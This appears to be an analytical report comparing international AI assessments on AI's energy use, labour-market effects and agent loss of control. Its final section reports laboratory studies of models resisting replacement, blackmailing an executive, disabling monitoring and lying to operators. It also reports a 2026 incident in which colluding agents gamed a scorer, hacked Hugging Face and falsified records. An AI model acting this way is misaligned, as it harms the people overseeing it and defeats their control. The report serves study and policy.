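The IEA's totals do not show how much of this electricity goes to AI. If the 2025 edition's range of 10–28% still held, AI would have used about 49–136 TWh in 2025. The true share may well be higher, because most of the data behind that range come from 2020 to 2023 and AI use has grown quickly since then.

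The IEA also tracks the sources of data centres' electricity. Coal supplies about 30%, renewables 27%, natural gas 26% and nuclear 15%, according to St. John (2026), in *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy*. The same amount of computing can therefore cause very different emissions, depending on where and when it runs.

### What counts as AI's energy

Training is the easiest part of AI's energy use to measure. Meta estimated that training its Llama 3 family of models caused emissions equal to 11,380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as a year of energy use in 1,484 average American homes. Google reported about 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma 2 models. Each model's training emissions occur once, but a popular model uses energy every day to answer questions. In 2022, before most people had tried a chatbot, Google and Meta reported that 60–70% of the energy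 for their AI work went to running models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, so counting only training leaves out most of the energy.

Data preparation accounted for 30% of the energy footprint of one of Meta's recommendation models in 2021. Data centres also need power for cooling and other overheads. These add about 10% to the energy used for computing in the most efficient large data centres, and about 60% on average across the industry.

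Estimates that cover only electricity miss the emissions from making the chips and buildings, which can be up to half of a model's total. Manufacturers keep their processes secret, so outsiders have little data on these emissions. Intel reported over 200,000 tonnes of direct emissions from its Ocotillo site in 2023, nearly 18 times Meta's figure for training Llama 3, but the site does not make chips only for AI.

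Reported emissions also depend on accounting rules. Meta reported that it had offset the emissions from training Llama 3 by buying an equivalent amount of renewable energy. A company that does this can report zero net emissions even if the power stations that supplied its data centres burned gas. Bengio warned that it is hard to check whether such purchases lead to emissions cuts that would not have happened anyway.

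### How the boundary changes AI's share

The 2025 Safety Report gives ranges for electricity use in 2022, with midpoints of 290 TWh for data centres, 310 TWh for transmission networks and 125 TWh for cryptocurrency mining. If AI used 20% of the electricity in data centres, or 58 TWh, and training took 30% of that, training would have used about 17 TWh.

| AI electricity counted | Total it is compared with | AI's share |
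|---|---|---|
| Training only, 17 TWh | Data centres, 290 TWh | 6% |
| All AI computing, 58 TWh | Data centres, 290 TWh | 20% |
| All AI computing, 58 TWh | Data centres and networks, 600 TWh | 10% |
| All AI computing and 20% of network use, 120 TWh | Data centres and networks, 600 TWh | 20% |
| All AI computing, 58 TWh | Data centres, networks and cryptocurrency mining, 725 TWh | 8% |

AI's share ranges from 6% to 20% across the rows, although they all describe the same machines in the same year. A company that wants to look environmentally responsible could cite the first row, and a campaigner could cite the second.

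The 2025 edition's estimate of AI's emissions mixes two of these boundaries. The 1% figure for energy-related emissions covers data centres and networks, but the 10–28% figure for AI's share covers only data centres. Bengio multiplied the two, which is valid only if AI accounts for the same share of emissions from networks as from data centres. If AI accounted for none of the networks' emissions, and data centres produced about half of the combined total, AI's share would be roughly 0.05–0.14%, half of his estimate.

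The 2024 edition attributed 1–1.5% of world electricity demand to data centres and networks together, while the 2025 edition attributed the same range to data centres alone. The figures for the EU, the United States and China also stayed the same. Networks use about as much electricity as data centres, so the two statements can hardly both be right. Neither this slip nor the previous one changes the conclusion that AI's global share was small and growing, but they show how easily a synthesis can misreport what its sources measured.

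### Efficiency and growth

The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year, while the energy needed for each unit of computation falls by about 26% a year. The energy needed to train these models therefore roughly triples each year, which is the rate behind the interim edition's 90 TWh figure.

Efficiency can also increase demand. When a car uses less fuel per kilometre, driving becomes cheaper and people drive more, so they save less fuel than expected. Economists call this the rebound effect. Cheaper AI could likewise lead companies to put it into more products. Google's data centres used 17% more energy in 2023 than in 2022, and its emissions from energy use rose by 37%, despite its work on carbon-free power. The company attributed the increases to its investment in AI.

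Internet traffic grew more than tenfold between 2010 and 2020, but data centres' electricity use rose by only 6% because hardware and buildings became much more efficient. A breakthrough in AI algorithms could similarly limit growth in electricity use, and shortages of chips or power could also slow it. The IEA's figures for 2024 and 2025 suggest that efficiency gains have not held down electricity use in the same way so far.

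### Whether specialists can fill the gap

There is a reasonable case for leaving energy to others. The IEA has the statistics and the staff, and Bengio relied on its work for several of his main figures. In June 2026 a UN University institute also published a report on AI's carbon, water and land footprints, electronic waste and the unequal distribution of these burdens (Alsop, *UN University calls for urgent, multi-stakeholder action*, 2026). It covers chip production and critical minerals too, according to The Independent's *UN issues stark warning over environmental impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Experts on energy and water are less likely to mix up measurement boundaries than a team chosen mainly for its knowledge of AI. A government that wants to know how much electricity data centres use in total therefore lost little when the Safety Report dropped the subject.

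The available energy totals don't isolate AI's share because they mostly describe data centres, which also do other work, such as storing photographs and running payrolls. For example, *UN chief urges AI firms to 'come clean' over environmental footprint* (Wright, 2026) cites a UN study which found that data centres used more electricity in 2025, across all their work, than all but ten countries.

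To separate the two, researchers need to know how people use AI models and how much computing each task takes. In 2025 Bengio reported that researchers did not know how much computation a given level of ability requires, which makes it hard to set an energy limit for a task such as generating an image. This is a question for AI experts as much as for energy experts. Future demand also depends on how fast AI improves and how widely people adopt AI agents, which both assessment series already study. The 2026 edition treats energy as a possible limit on AI progress, so its writers needed to know about AI's power demand anyway. They could have taken the totals from the IEA and added a page or two on AI's share and its main uncertainties. The omission left a gap, though a smaller one than the loss of 11 pages suggests.

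Assessments cannot replace data that companies do not disclose. The reporting rules in early 2025 did not require developers to report training separately from use, or general-purpose AI separately from other systems. Europe has since begun to require data centre operators to report their water consumption, but those reports do not show how much of it is due to AI. In June 2026 Guterres proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, under which companies would disclose their carbon emissions and use of water and land. He also asked them to run their facilities on renewable electricity by 2030, as St. John reported.

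The COP31 climate conference in Türkiye took up the same demand in November. New guidance from an initiative co-chaired by the UN, UNESCO and Brazil calls on AI companies to publish their energy, carbon, water and land footprints, according to allAfrica. To support their concerns, the co-chairs cited the UN Panel's warning that AI produces fluent text more easily than factual text, but not its findings on the environment. Türkiye also launched a voluntary pledge to reduce AI's footprint. Its industry minister announced 80 endorsements but did not say how many came from countries and how many from companies, according to AFP's *UN climate chief highlights AI’s ‘potential’ and ‘peril’ at COP31*. Unless companies disclose more, the Panel's members will have to base their environment brief largely on outside estimates, as Bengio did in 2025.

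## How the reports weigh conflicting evidence on jobs

Payroll companies and tax offices count workers regularly, but careful studies of their records seem to disagree. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI compares two of these studies. One found that in the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others. The other found that in Denmark, the effects on employment, hours and pay were close to zero.

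### Two studies and what they compared

The American figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could do or help with the work, whether or not anyone was using it. They then compared young workers in the most exposed occupations with older workers in the same occupations and with young workers in less exposed ones.

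In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, the young workers' employment had fallen by 13% in relative terms since generative AI came into wide use. This estimate adjusts for shocks to individual firms, so if a bank has a bad year and cuts staff in every department, those cuts do not count as an effect of AI.

A government cannot tell from a relative decline in employment how many people are out of work. If employment in less exposed jobs grows by 23% and employment in exposed jobs stays flat, the exposed group is 19% behind, even though it has lost no jobs.

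The Danish economists, Humlum and Vestergaard, measured AI use directly. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 on whether they used chatbots, and linked the answers to official employment records. They found almost no difference in how pay and hours changed between workers who used chatbots and those who did not.

| | American study | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
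| Data | ADP payroll records | Worker surveys linked to official records |
| Measure of AI | Whether AI could do the occupation's tasks | Whether workers used chatbots |
| Comparison group | Young workers in less exposed jobs, and older workers in the same jobs | Workers who did not use chatbots |
| Main outcome | Number of people employed | Pay and hours |
| Dates | First published August 2025, now covers data to June 2026 | Surveys in late 2023 and 2024 |
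| Result | 13% relative decline for ages 22 to 25, later 19% | Effects near zero |

### Why both results can be right

The Panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. This is plausible, since collective agreements set pay and conditions for most Danish workers and may change slowly. But the studies differ in too many other ways to support that conclusion on their own.

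The 2026 Safety Report also cites national studies from Denmark and the United States, neither of which found a discernible relationship between AI and overall employment. It cites a British study as well, in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts. The apparent conflict exists even within the United States, where the evidence shows a decline in employment among young workers but no visible change overall.

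Age explains much of the conflict in the evidence. If workers aged 22 to 25 hold a tenth of the jobs in an exposed occupation and their employment falls by 15%, the occupation loses only 1.5% of its jobs, and growth of 1.7% among older workers makes up for the loss. Brynjolfsson's research group gives this explanation in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026): total employment changes little because older workers and less exposed occupations show no such disruption.

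Findings also depend on which outcome a study measures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted mainly by changing how many people they employed, and much less by changing pay. Research in the 2026 edition suggests why employment and pay can diverge. When AI takes over a job's simpler tasks, the remaining work requires more skill, so wages rise but fewer people are employed. If it takes over the expert tasks instead, more people can do the job, so employment grows but wages fall. A study of pay alone could therefore miss a loss of entry-level jobs. This cannot fully explain the conflicting findings, though, because the UN Panel also reports near-zero effects on hiring in Denmark.

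Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't can miss effects on hiring that reach both groups. If a company finds that a team with AI needs fewer beginners, it may hire fewer people whether or not each applicant would have used a chatbot, and the difference between the groups could stay near zero. The American method avoids this problem, but an occupation can be highly exposed to AI in theory while few employers use AI.

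The Danish surveys were also taken early, in 2023 and 2024, so they would not show an effect that appeared only once AI use was common. According to Bengio and colleagues, 30% of American workers used general-purpose AI in December 2024, and 46% did by mid-2025.

### Remote work and other rival causes

Factors other than AI may explain part of the American decline, and critics objected as soon as the study appeared, according to Fortune (2026). Many programmers and customer service staff are exposed to AI because they work on computers, which also lets them work from home. A manager with a remote team may prefer experienced staff, since it is harder to train a beginner over video calls. That would reduce jobs for young people in exposed occupations without affecting their older colleagues, which is the pattern in the payroll data. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies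 that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations. They found the same pattern when they excluded technology firms and when they excluded occupations suited to remote work. They also controlled for firm-level shocks, such as a bad year that hits a whole company. This control does not remove changes that affect beginners in particular occupations across many companies, such as employers asking for more experience after over-hiring.

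SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. These studies make it less likely that the pattern is limited to ADP's customers. But the timing is a further difficulty, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and any decline that began before then must have had another cause.

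The evidence that young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind is therefore strong. The evidence that AI is the main reason is weaker.

### How the three assessments summarise the evidence

The 2025 edition relied mostly on estimates of which jobs AI could affect and on studies of how much faster people worked with it, because few measurements of employment were available. For example, customer service agents became 14% more productive with AI, and programmers finished one coding task 55.8% faster. Neither result shows whether an employer will then hire more people or fewer.

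The report also cited some more direct evidence. Four months after ChatGPT's release, one online labour platform had 2% fewer writing jobs, and writers' monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2%. In a survey of American firms that used AI, 27% said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks, but only 5% reported any change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases. The report still said that AI would probably transform many jobs and displace some workers. It did not estimate how many or when, and said that economists disagreed about whether widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years.

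By the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues could add the national studies and the findings on young workers. In their opening box, they give both results in consecutive sentences and specify which workers each concerns, so an official who reads only the box learns that overall employment had held steady while some young workers were worse off. This is better than averaging the studies or choosing one result over the other.

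The reports also add to the evidence on online freelancing. After ChatGPT's release, demand for freelance translation and writing dropped sharply, but demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24%. Freelance markets respond quickly because clients can stop buying without dismissing anyone. The results may therefore be an early sign of what salaried workers will experience, or they may apply only to freelancing.

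The main text of the 2026 edition reports that studies find "no discernible relationship" between AI and overall employment, but its summary of what is new says they show that AI "had no effect". Failing to detect an effect is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. The 2026 edition also illustrates uneven adoption with US figures of 18% in the information sector and 1.4% in construction and agriculture. The 2025 edition gave the same figures as shares of businesses using AI of any kind. The 2026 edition omits that detail, so a reader could take them for recent figures on general-purpose AI.

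The shorter section in the 2026 edition also omits figures on how job losses affect people, though it mentions hardship for displaced workers. The 2025 edition cited research in which people who lost their jobs involuntarily earned 5–30% less for up to 20 years, even after finding new work, and had a 50–100% higher risk of death in the following year. It also cited an estimate that AI threatened twice as large a share of women's jobs as of men's. These figures would help a finance minister decide how much to spend on support before the evidence on AI is complete.

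The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the most explicit about uncertainty, stating in its list of evidence gaps that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about how AI affects the labour market. It adds that economies have created new kinds of work in the past, but that this work is not automatically good or widely available, which could leave people early in their careers exposed. It also warns about "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, especially when companies attribute layoffs to it. The number of layoffs that employers attribute to AI is therefore poor evidence of how many jobs it has replaced.

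The Panel is less careful elsewhere. Its chapter on the economy cites the American and Danish studies as evidence on productivity, but the results it quotes concern employment, pay and hours. The executive summary mentions neither study, so ministers who read only it will not learn that young workers in one large economy may already be losing ground. The summary repeats the chapter's figure on new jobs without naming the country it covers, and warns that AI could displace workers unless there is investment in skills and institutions.

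The Panel's figure of roughly 15% also differs slightly from the 13% in the paper's first version, which is the version the Panel cites. The members probably used a later version, since the gap kept growing.

### Forecasts from under 1% to tenfold growth

The two editions of the Safety Report describe the disagreement among economists mostly in words. The Panel's members give numbers and say the forecasts "span an order of magnitude", but the figures in their own text cover a wider range.

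The lowest forecast is from Daron Acemoglu, a Senior Adviser to the 2026 Safety Report, who expects AI to raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.71% over ten years. Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not account for. Goldman Sachs expected AI to raise global GDP by 7% over a decade. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters, whose median forecast for annual US productivity growth by 2030 was 1.2%. Korinek and Suh model a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold, but wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero.

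These figures use different units, so the table converts them where possible.

| Forecast | What it measures | Figure | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI's effect on total factor productivity | At most 0.71% in ten years | 0.71% |
| Goldman Sachs | AI's effect on world output | 7% in ten years | 7% |
| Karger and colleagues, median | US total factor productivity growth | 1.2% a year | About 13% if it lasted |
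| Karger and colleagues, rapid AI progress | US total factor productivity growth | 1.9–2.0% a year | 21–22% if it lasted |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Total output | About tenfold | No date given |

Acemoglu's estimate of "under 1%" covers a decade, while the 1.2% from Karger's experts covers a single year, so the two are further apart than they look. The Panel's account of the survey is also inconsistent. The main text describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity growth, while the footnote describes it as total productivity growth. If productivity would have grown by 0.8% a year without AI, the footnote's version means that AI adds only 0.4 percentage points a year, or about 4% over ten years. The footnote's wording is more specific, which suggests that its version is correct.

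Much of the range in forecasts comes from assumptions about how many tasks businesses will find it worthwhile to hand over to AI. A low forecast might assume that AI takes over 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years and makes them 15% cheaper, which would raise productivity by 0.75%. The share could be that small because AI may be able to do a task but still cost more than a person. The 2025 edition cited an estimate that businesses would save money by automating only 23% of the visual tasks, such as inspecting products, that computers could technically do. Cheaper AI would raise that share and therefore the productivity forecast.

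Bottlenecks also limit growth. If a job consists of ten steps that take an hour each and AI does five of them instantly, the job still takes five hours, and AI can't shorten it further until it can do some of the other steps. Economists who expect many such bottlenecks predict slower growth than those who expect AI to work around them.

Predictions about wages depend mainly on whether they assume that important tasks will remain that only people can do. If such tasks remain, the people who can do them may become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. If machines can do nearly everything, no employer has to pay a person more than the machine costs. In the scenario the Panel cites, wages collapse once automation passes about 80% of tasks. That threshold comes from the model's assumptions, so governments shouldn't treat it as a measured tipping point.

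Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement about jobs to differing views on whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable work more cheaply than people. The Panel's members point out that most of the disagreement about economic effects in Karger's survey remained even when experts assumed the same progress in AI. These explanations can both be true, because the survey asked about 2030 and Bengio and colleagues also consider a more distant future. For a government planning the next few years, the survey suggests that better evidence on how firms and workers adapt would resolve more of the uncertainty than better forecasts of AI's abilities.

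The Panel also warns against reading too much into today's weak effects. Firms have to retrain staff, organise data and change how they work before they benefit from a new technology, so productivity may stagnate at first and rise later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. This is a good reason not to rule out large effects, but it makes high forecasts hard to disprove, since their supporters can attribute each disappointing year to the early part of the curve. Forecasts are therefore more useful if they state when the gains should appear.

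### Workers the studies leave out

The American and Danish studies both rely on formal employment records, so they miss any effect of AI on the incomes of street traders and unregistered domestic workers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites research on Latin America that found exposure to generative AI concentrated among urban, educated workers in formal jobs. It also cites an International Monetary Fund analysis that found lower exposure and less digital readiness to adopt AI in emerging and developing economies.

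Countries whose jobs are less exposed to AI also stand to gain less from it. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that AI could affect around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, and that it could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. These estimates describe potential effects and don't show what has happened to workers in poorer countries.

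Such workers can also lose their jobs when another company adopts AI. If a British company automates its customer service, it may end a contract with a call centre in the Philippines. A study of AI use among Filipino firms would not detect the cause, and British employment data would not show the lost jobs. Bengio and colleagues mention this threat to outsourcing, which has helped several countries develop, but they have no measurements of it.

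Data on adoption are also more limited outside rich countries. The 2026 edition's map of AI use by country relies largely on data from Microsoft Windows users, adjusted for differences in computer ownership and for use on phones. In countries where most people go online by phone, the estimates depend heavily on those adjustments.

### What the August 2026 data add

The main new evidence since the UN Panel's report is an update of the American study. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the gap had widened to 19%. The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025) draws on records of millions of workers up to June 2026. The gap had grown steadily over the year, which makes a brief shock or a chance result less likely. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the economists found no evidence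 of economy-wide job losses.

The update therefore strengthens the contrast that Bengio and colleagues drew between employment among young workers and employment overall, and gives governments more reason to watch entry-level hiring. It does not show that AI caused the gap, because it still relies on how exposed occupations are to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes studies of this kind as examining how employment trends correlate with exposure to AI or use of it.

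Some of the missing data should be easy to collect. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP now publish monthly figures by age and exposure, so researchers do not have to wait for the next annual assessment. But the charts that SIEPR reproduces include only firms that used ADP throughout a five-year period, so they leave out start-ups founded during that time, some of which may be hiring young people for work that AI has created. Including these start-ups would show whether jobs have disappeared or moved to new firms.

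A stronger test would link each firm's actual use of AI to its payroll records. If AI is the cause, hiring of beginners should fall after a firm adopts it, and by more than at similar firms that adopt later. If remote work is the cause, the decline should be larger where remote work is more common, whether or not a firm uses AI. Researchers would also need to separate dismissals from vacancies that employers never advertised, because the people affected need different help in each case.

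Repeating the Danish study with 2026 data and separate results for workers under 26 would show how much of the contrast with the United States comes from differences in dates and age groups. If young Danes in exposed jobs still kept pace with their peers, the UN Panel's explanation based on institutions would become much more convincing. Developers could help by giving statistical offices privacy-protected data on who uses their products at work, which the Panel's members say national statistics will need. Countries with many informal workers would still need household surveys, because payroll records don't cover these workers, who are the most likely to be missing from the present studies.

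## How the reports judge AI agents and loss of control

Researchers who study severe loss of control have nothing like the before-and-after payroll records that economists use to study how a technology affects jobs, because no AI system has ever permanently escaped human control. They have to judge the risk from indirect evidence and, since the summer of 2026, from the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Four kinds of evidence

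The oldest evidence is a theoretical argument that predates any system capable of resisting a shutdown. Most goals are easier to reach without interruption, so a system trained to complete tasks might resist being shut down even though nobody trained it to protect itself. Governments can't use this argument alone to estimate how likely the danger is, because that depends on whether real training methods produce systems that pursue goals so single-mindedly.

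Capability tests measure whether a system could do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. If the system fails every test, and the testers have drawn out everything it can do, the danger is not yet present. A pass shows that the system has the ability, but not whether it would use it.

In laboratory studies of behaviour, researchers put a model into an invented situation and record what it does. They can prove that a behaviour is possible, but they cannot use their percentages to estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use, because they chose the situation.

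A real incident shows that harm can happen outside a planned experiment. But several things have usually gone wrong at once, the developer holds most of the records, and nobody counts the similar runs in which nothing happened. An investigator can therefore learn a lot about one event without knowing how common such events are.

### Two laboratory studies

The 2026 Safety Report's example of Claude Opus 3 giving false answers to its managers comes from a December 2024 study by Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers gave six models goals such as speeding up renewable energy adoption. The models then found planted documents showing that their operators had other aims or intended to replace them. Five of the six acted against the operators in at least one scenario, for example by trying to switch off monitoring or copy themselves to another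 server. When researchers questioned OpenAI's o1 afterwards, it kept to its false account in more than 85% of its answers.

The UN Panel's members drew on similar findings in July 2026. The Citizen quotes them as saying that AI systems in laboratories "have been shown to violate their safety instructions to avoid being shut down". Anthropic reported results of this kind in 2025, after giving 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

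The main objection is that these set-ups provoke the behaviour. Apollo told some models to pursue their goal at all costs. Anthropic wrote a threat and a means of averting it into its scenario, and left the model few other options. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may just be continuing a familiar kind of story. In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute compared such studies to 1970s ape-language research, in which scientists relied on striking anecdotes, used too few control conditions and described animals' behaviour in human terms.

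This objection is strong against treating 96% as a forecast, but weaker against the claim that models can act this way, which is all that such studies need to show. Comparisons between conditions are also more informative than single rates. In one version of Anthropic's test, the model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in less than 7% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. Tests may therefore underestimate bad behaviour, although what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its actions.

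### How the judgement changed from 2024 to 2026

Some researchers use "loss of control" to mean the sudden escape of a powerful system from a developer's laboratory, while others mean a gradual process in which humanity loses its influence, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The 2025 Safety Report covered both. It called the first active loss of control, in which a system works against its overseers, and the second passive, in which people hand over so many decisions that they no longer exercise meaningful oversight.

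The table compares the three editions of the Safety Report with the UN Panel's brief of September 2026.

| | Meaning of loss of control | Judgement of existing systems | Reported expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim edition, May 2024 | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | No significant risk, because their abilities are limited | Implausible, likely, or unlikely but severe enough to consider |
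| Safety Report, January 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | Unable to cause it, though some have rudimentary versions of relevant abilities | Implausible, likely, or a modest risk that deserves attention because it is severe |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | The same | Still unable to cause it, but improving in relevant areas | Still divided |
| UN Panel's brief, September 2026 | Humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system | Stopping one incident does not show that humans can keep control | Plausible or highly unlikely, with no reliable estimate |

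In 2025, Bengio wrote that the loss-of-control scenarios experts discuss most often would require two things. Future systems would need much greater abilities than systems had then, such as planning over long periods, hacking, persuading people and evading oversight. They would also have to use these abilities against human control, either because someone had designed them to or because training had gone wrong. The House of Lords Library notes that the edition reported that some systems had begun to show early forms of the abilities that undermine oversight, but that nobody knew how fast these abilities would develop or whether AI systems would use them.

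The range of expert opinion hardly changed in these years. The wide spread quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* dates from January 2025, and the Panel's members still described a similar division in September 2026. A weakness of reporting opinion as a range is that a minister learns that experts disagree, but not how many hold each view or what evidence would change their minds.

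Descriptions of existing systems changed more. In early 2025, Bengio told the Guardian that agents were still in development and could not plan far enough ahead to replace jobs wholesale. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, and that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often.

The UN Panel's most direct statement on the subject in July 2026, quoted by The Citizen, is that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". This is a modest claim, since engineers can rarely guarantee how complex software will behave. It matters most for a hospital or power company that would give an agent access to critical equipment, where even a small chance of disobedience could be unacceptable.

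The Panel's later definition also sets a lower threshold than the Safety Report's, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control. A company that could not reliably stop its agents for a week, but then regained control, would arguably have lost control under the Panel's definition but not under the Safety Report's. The Panel's members call the more serious outcomes "severe" loss of control, and governments need to check which meaning an official or journalist intends.

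### Why agents are harder to assess

A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may take thousands of actions before anyone looks. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that Bengio, at the February 2026 summit in India, identified agents as a key emerging risk because they can work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, all of which reduces human oversight. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent behaves on its third day of work has to run it for three days, and someone then has to read the record.

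The second difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that behaves well in a test may be safe, or it may behave differently when nothing suggests a test. Good results have therefore become less reassuring, though a bad result still proves that the model can do harm. Developers can make tests more realistic, but each improvement helps only until models learn to recognise the new tests.

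Agents also affect one another. Agents that can exchange messages may divide up the work, share what they learn and persuade each other to join in, even if an evaluator has run one agent a thousand times and found nothing worrying. The Hugging Face incident is a concrete example.

### The incident of summer 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the company had switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products because it wanted to see the agents' full abilities and intended to keep them in an isolated test environment. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and to collaborate more with other agents.

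Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into by the method the instructions required. Agents given impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and some found a means of communicating with other agents, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The agents worked together on ways to make a cheated result look legitimate to the automated scorer. To learn how the scorer worked, about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face,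 which stored data on other runs of the test.

The agents had found a way to produce passing answers within four hours, so they spent days trying to get round a check that OpenAI had not switched on. They had inferred the check from a published paper describing the test.

Metz and Stone report that OpenAI knew by late May that models under test had reached the open internet. OpenAI later acknowledged that early signals could have triggered a faster response. Hugging Face cut the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its systems on 19 July and, a day later, connected it with the attack.

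### The UN Panel's thematic brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), two months later. In it, Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long considered dangerous in combination: an AI system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings give it the chance. He says all three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

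A goal is misaligned if it conflicts with what the people in charge intend. In the brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the Panel's members distinguish misalignment from ordinary error. A system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge usually improves as it becomes more capable. But if a system is steadily pursuing an unwanted goal, added capability can make the problem worse, because the system gets better at reaching that goal. The members regard the incident as misalignment, since the agents collectively pursued cheating, which nobody had assigned to them.

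The capability was the agents' skill in hacking and coordinating, and the permissive environment consisted of gaps in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's defences. The Panel's members list failures in network isolation, monitoring, response, and the handling of passwords and other credentials. They conclude that companies need several layers of safeguards.

The three conditions are useful because removing any one would probably have prevented the break-in. Fewer agents would have started to cheat if the tasks had been solvable, less capable agents would have failed to break in, and better isolation would have kept them inside the test. But the conditions do not measure how close the incident came to anything worse, because each could be present to a small or large degree.

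The members offer two readings of the incident. The first, which they call the default interpretation, is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The second, which they consider more serious, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better security would solve much of the problem under the first reading, but under the second it would work only until agents became good enough to get around it.

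According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, failures can cross company and national borders, and no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The report therefore reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, as options for governments. It suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security between states as well as of how companies govern themselves.

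The Panel declines to estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This is the right approach to a single incident, because stopping the agents involved is little evidence that more capable ones could be stopped.

The press release is less measured in places. It states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but in this case OpenAI had deliberately disabled several of its usual safeguards. The incident shows that the remaining safeguards were inadequate for that test. It is much weaker evidence about everyday products with their safeguards switched on.

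### What METR could establish

METR's findings support much of the Panel's account, particularly on the agents' cooperation. The agents sometimes achieved things that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have managed even with much more time. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of 533 agents in contact with the others before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it.

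The agents' chain of thought, the text a model produces while working out what to do, often described the attack as out of scope or unethical. In a passage quoted in Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026), the Panel's members rely on this text to call the conduct malicious, saying that the agents identified their actions as unauthorised, carried them out anyway and tried to hide them.

In the cases METR examined, agents that discussed altering their records reasoned about misleading the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified entries, but all the ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the most severe cases, an agent wrote an innocent-looking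 description for a harmful change to Hugging Face's code.

This difference affects how alarming the incident is, because an agent that cheats to get a better score is a smaller threat than one that plots against the people overseeing it, even if both hide what they do. But methods that deceive a scorer could also deceive a person who relied on the same records, so the distinction is only partly reassuring.

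The Panel's account of agents sacrificing themselves also needs qualification. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the brief as saying that agents willingly risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group. METR found agents that took such risks with their own tasks, but some had been recruited by other agents because they had little computing budget left. One recruiting agent pointed out that the recipient already expected disqualification and so had nothing to lose.

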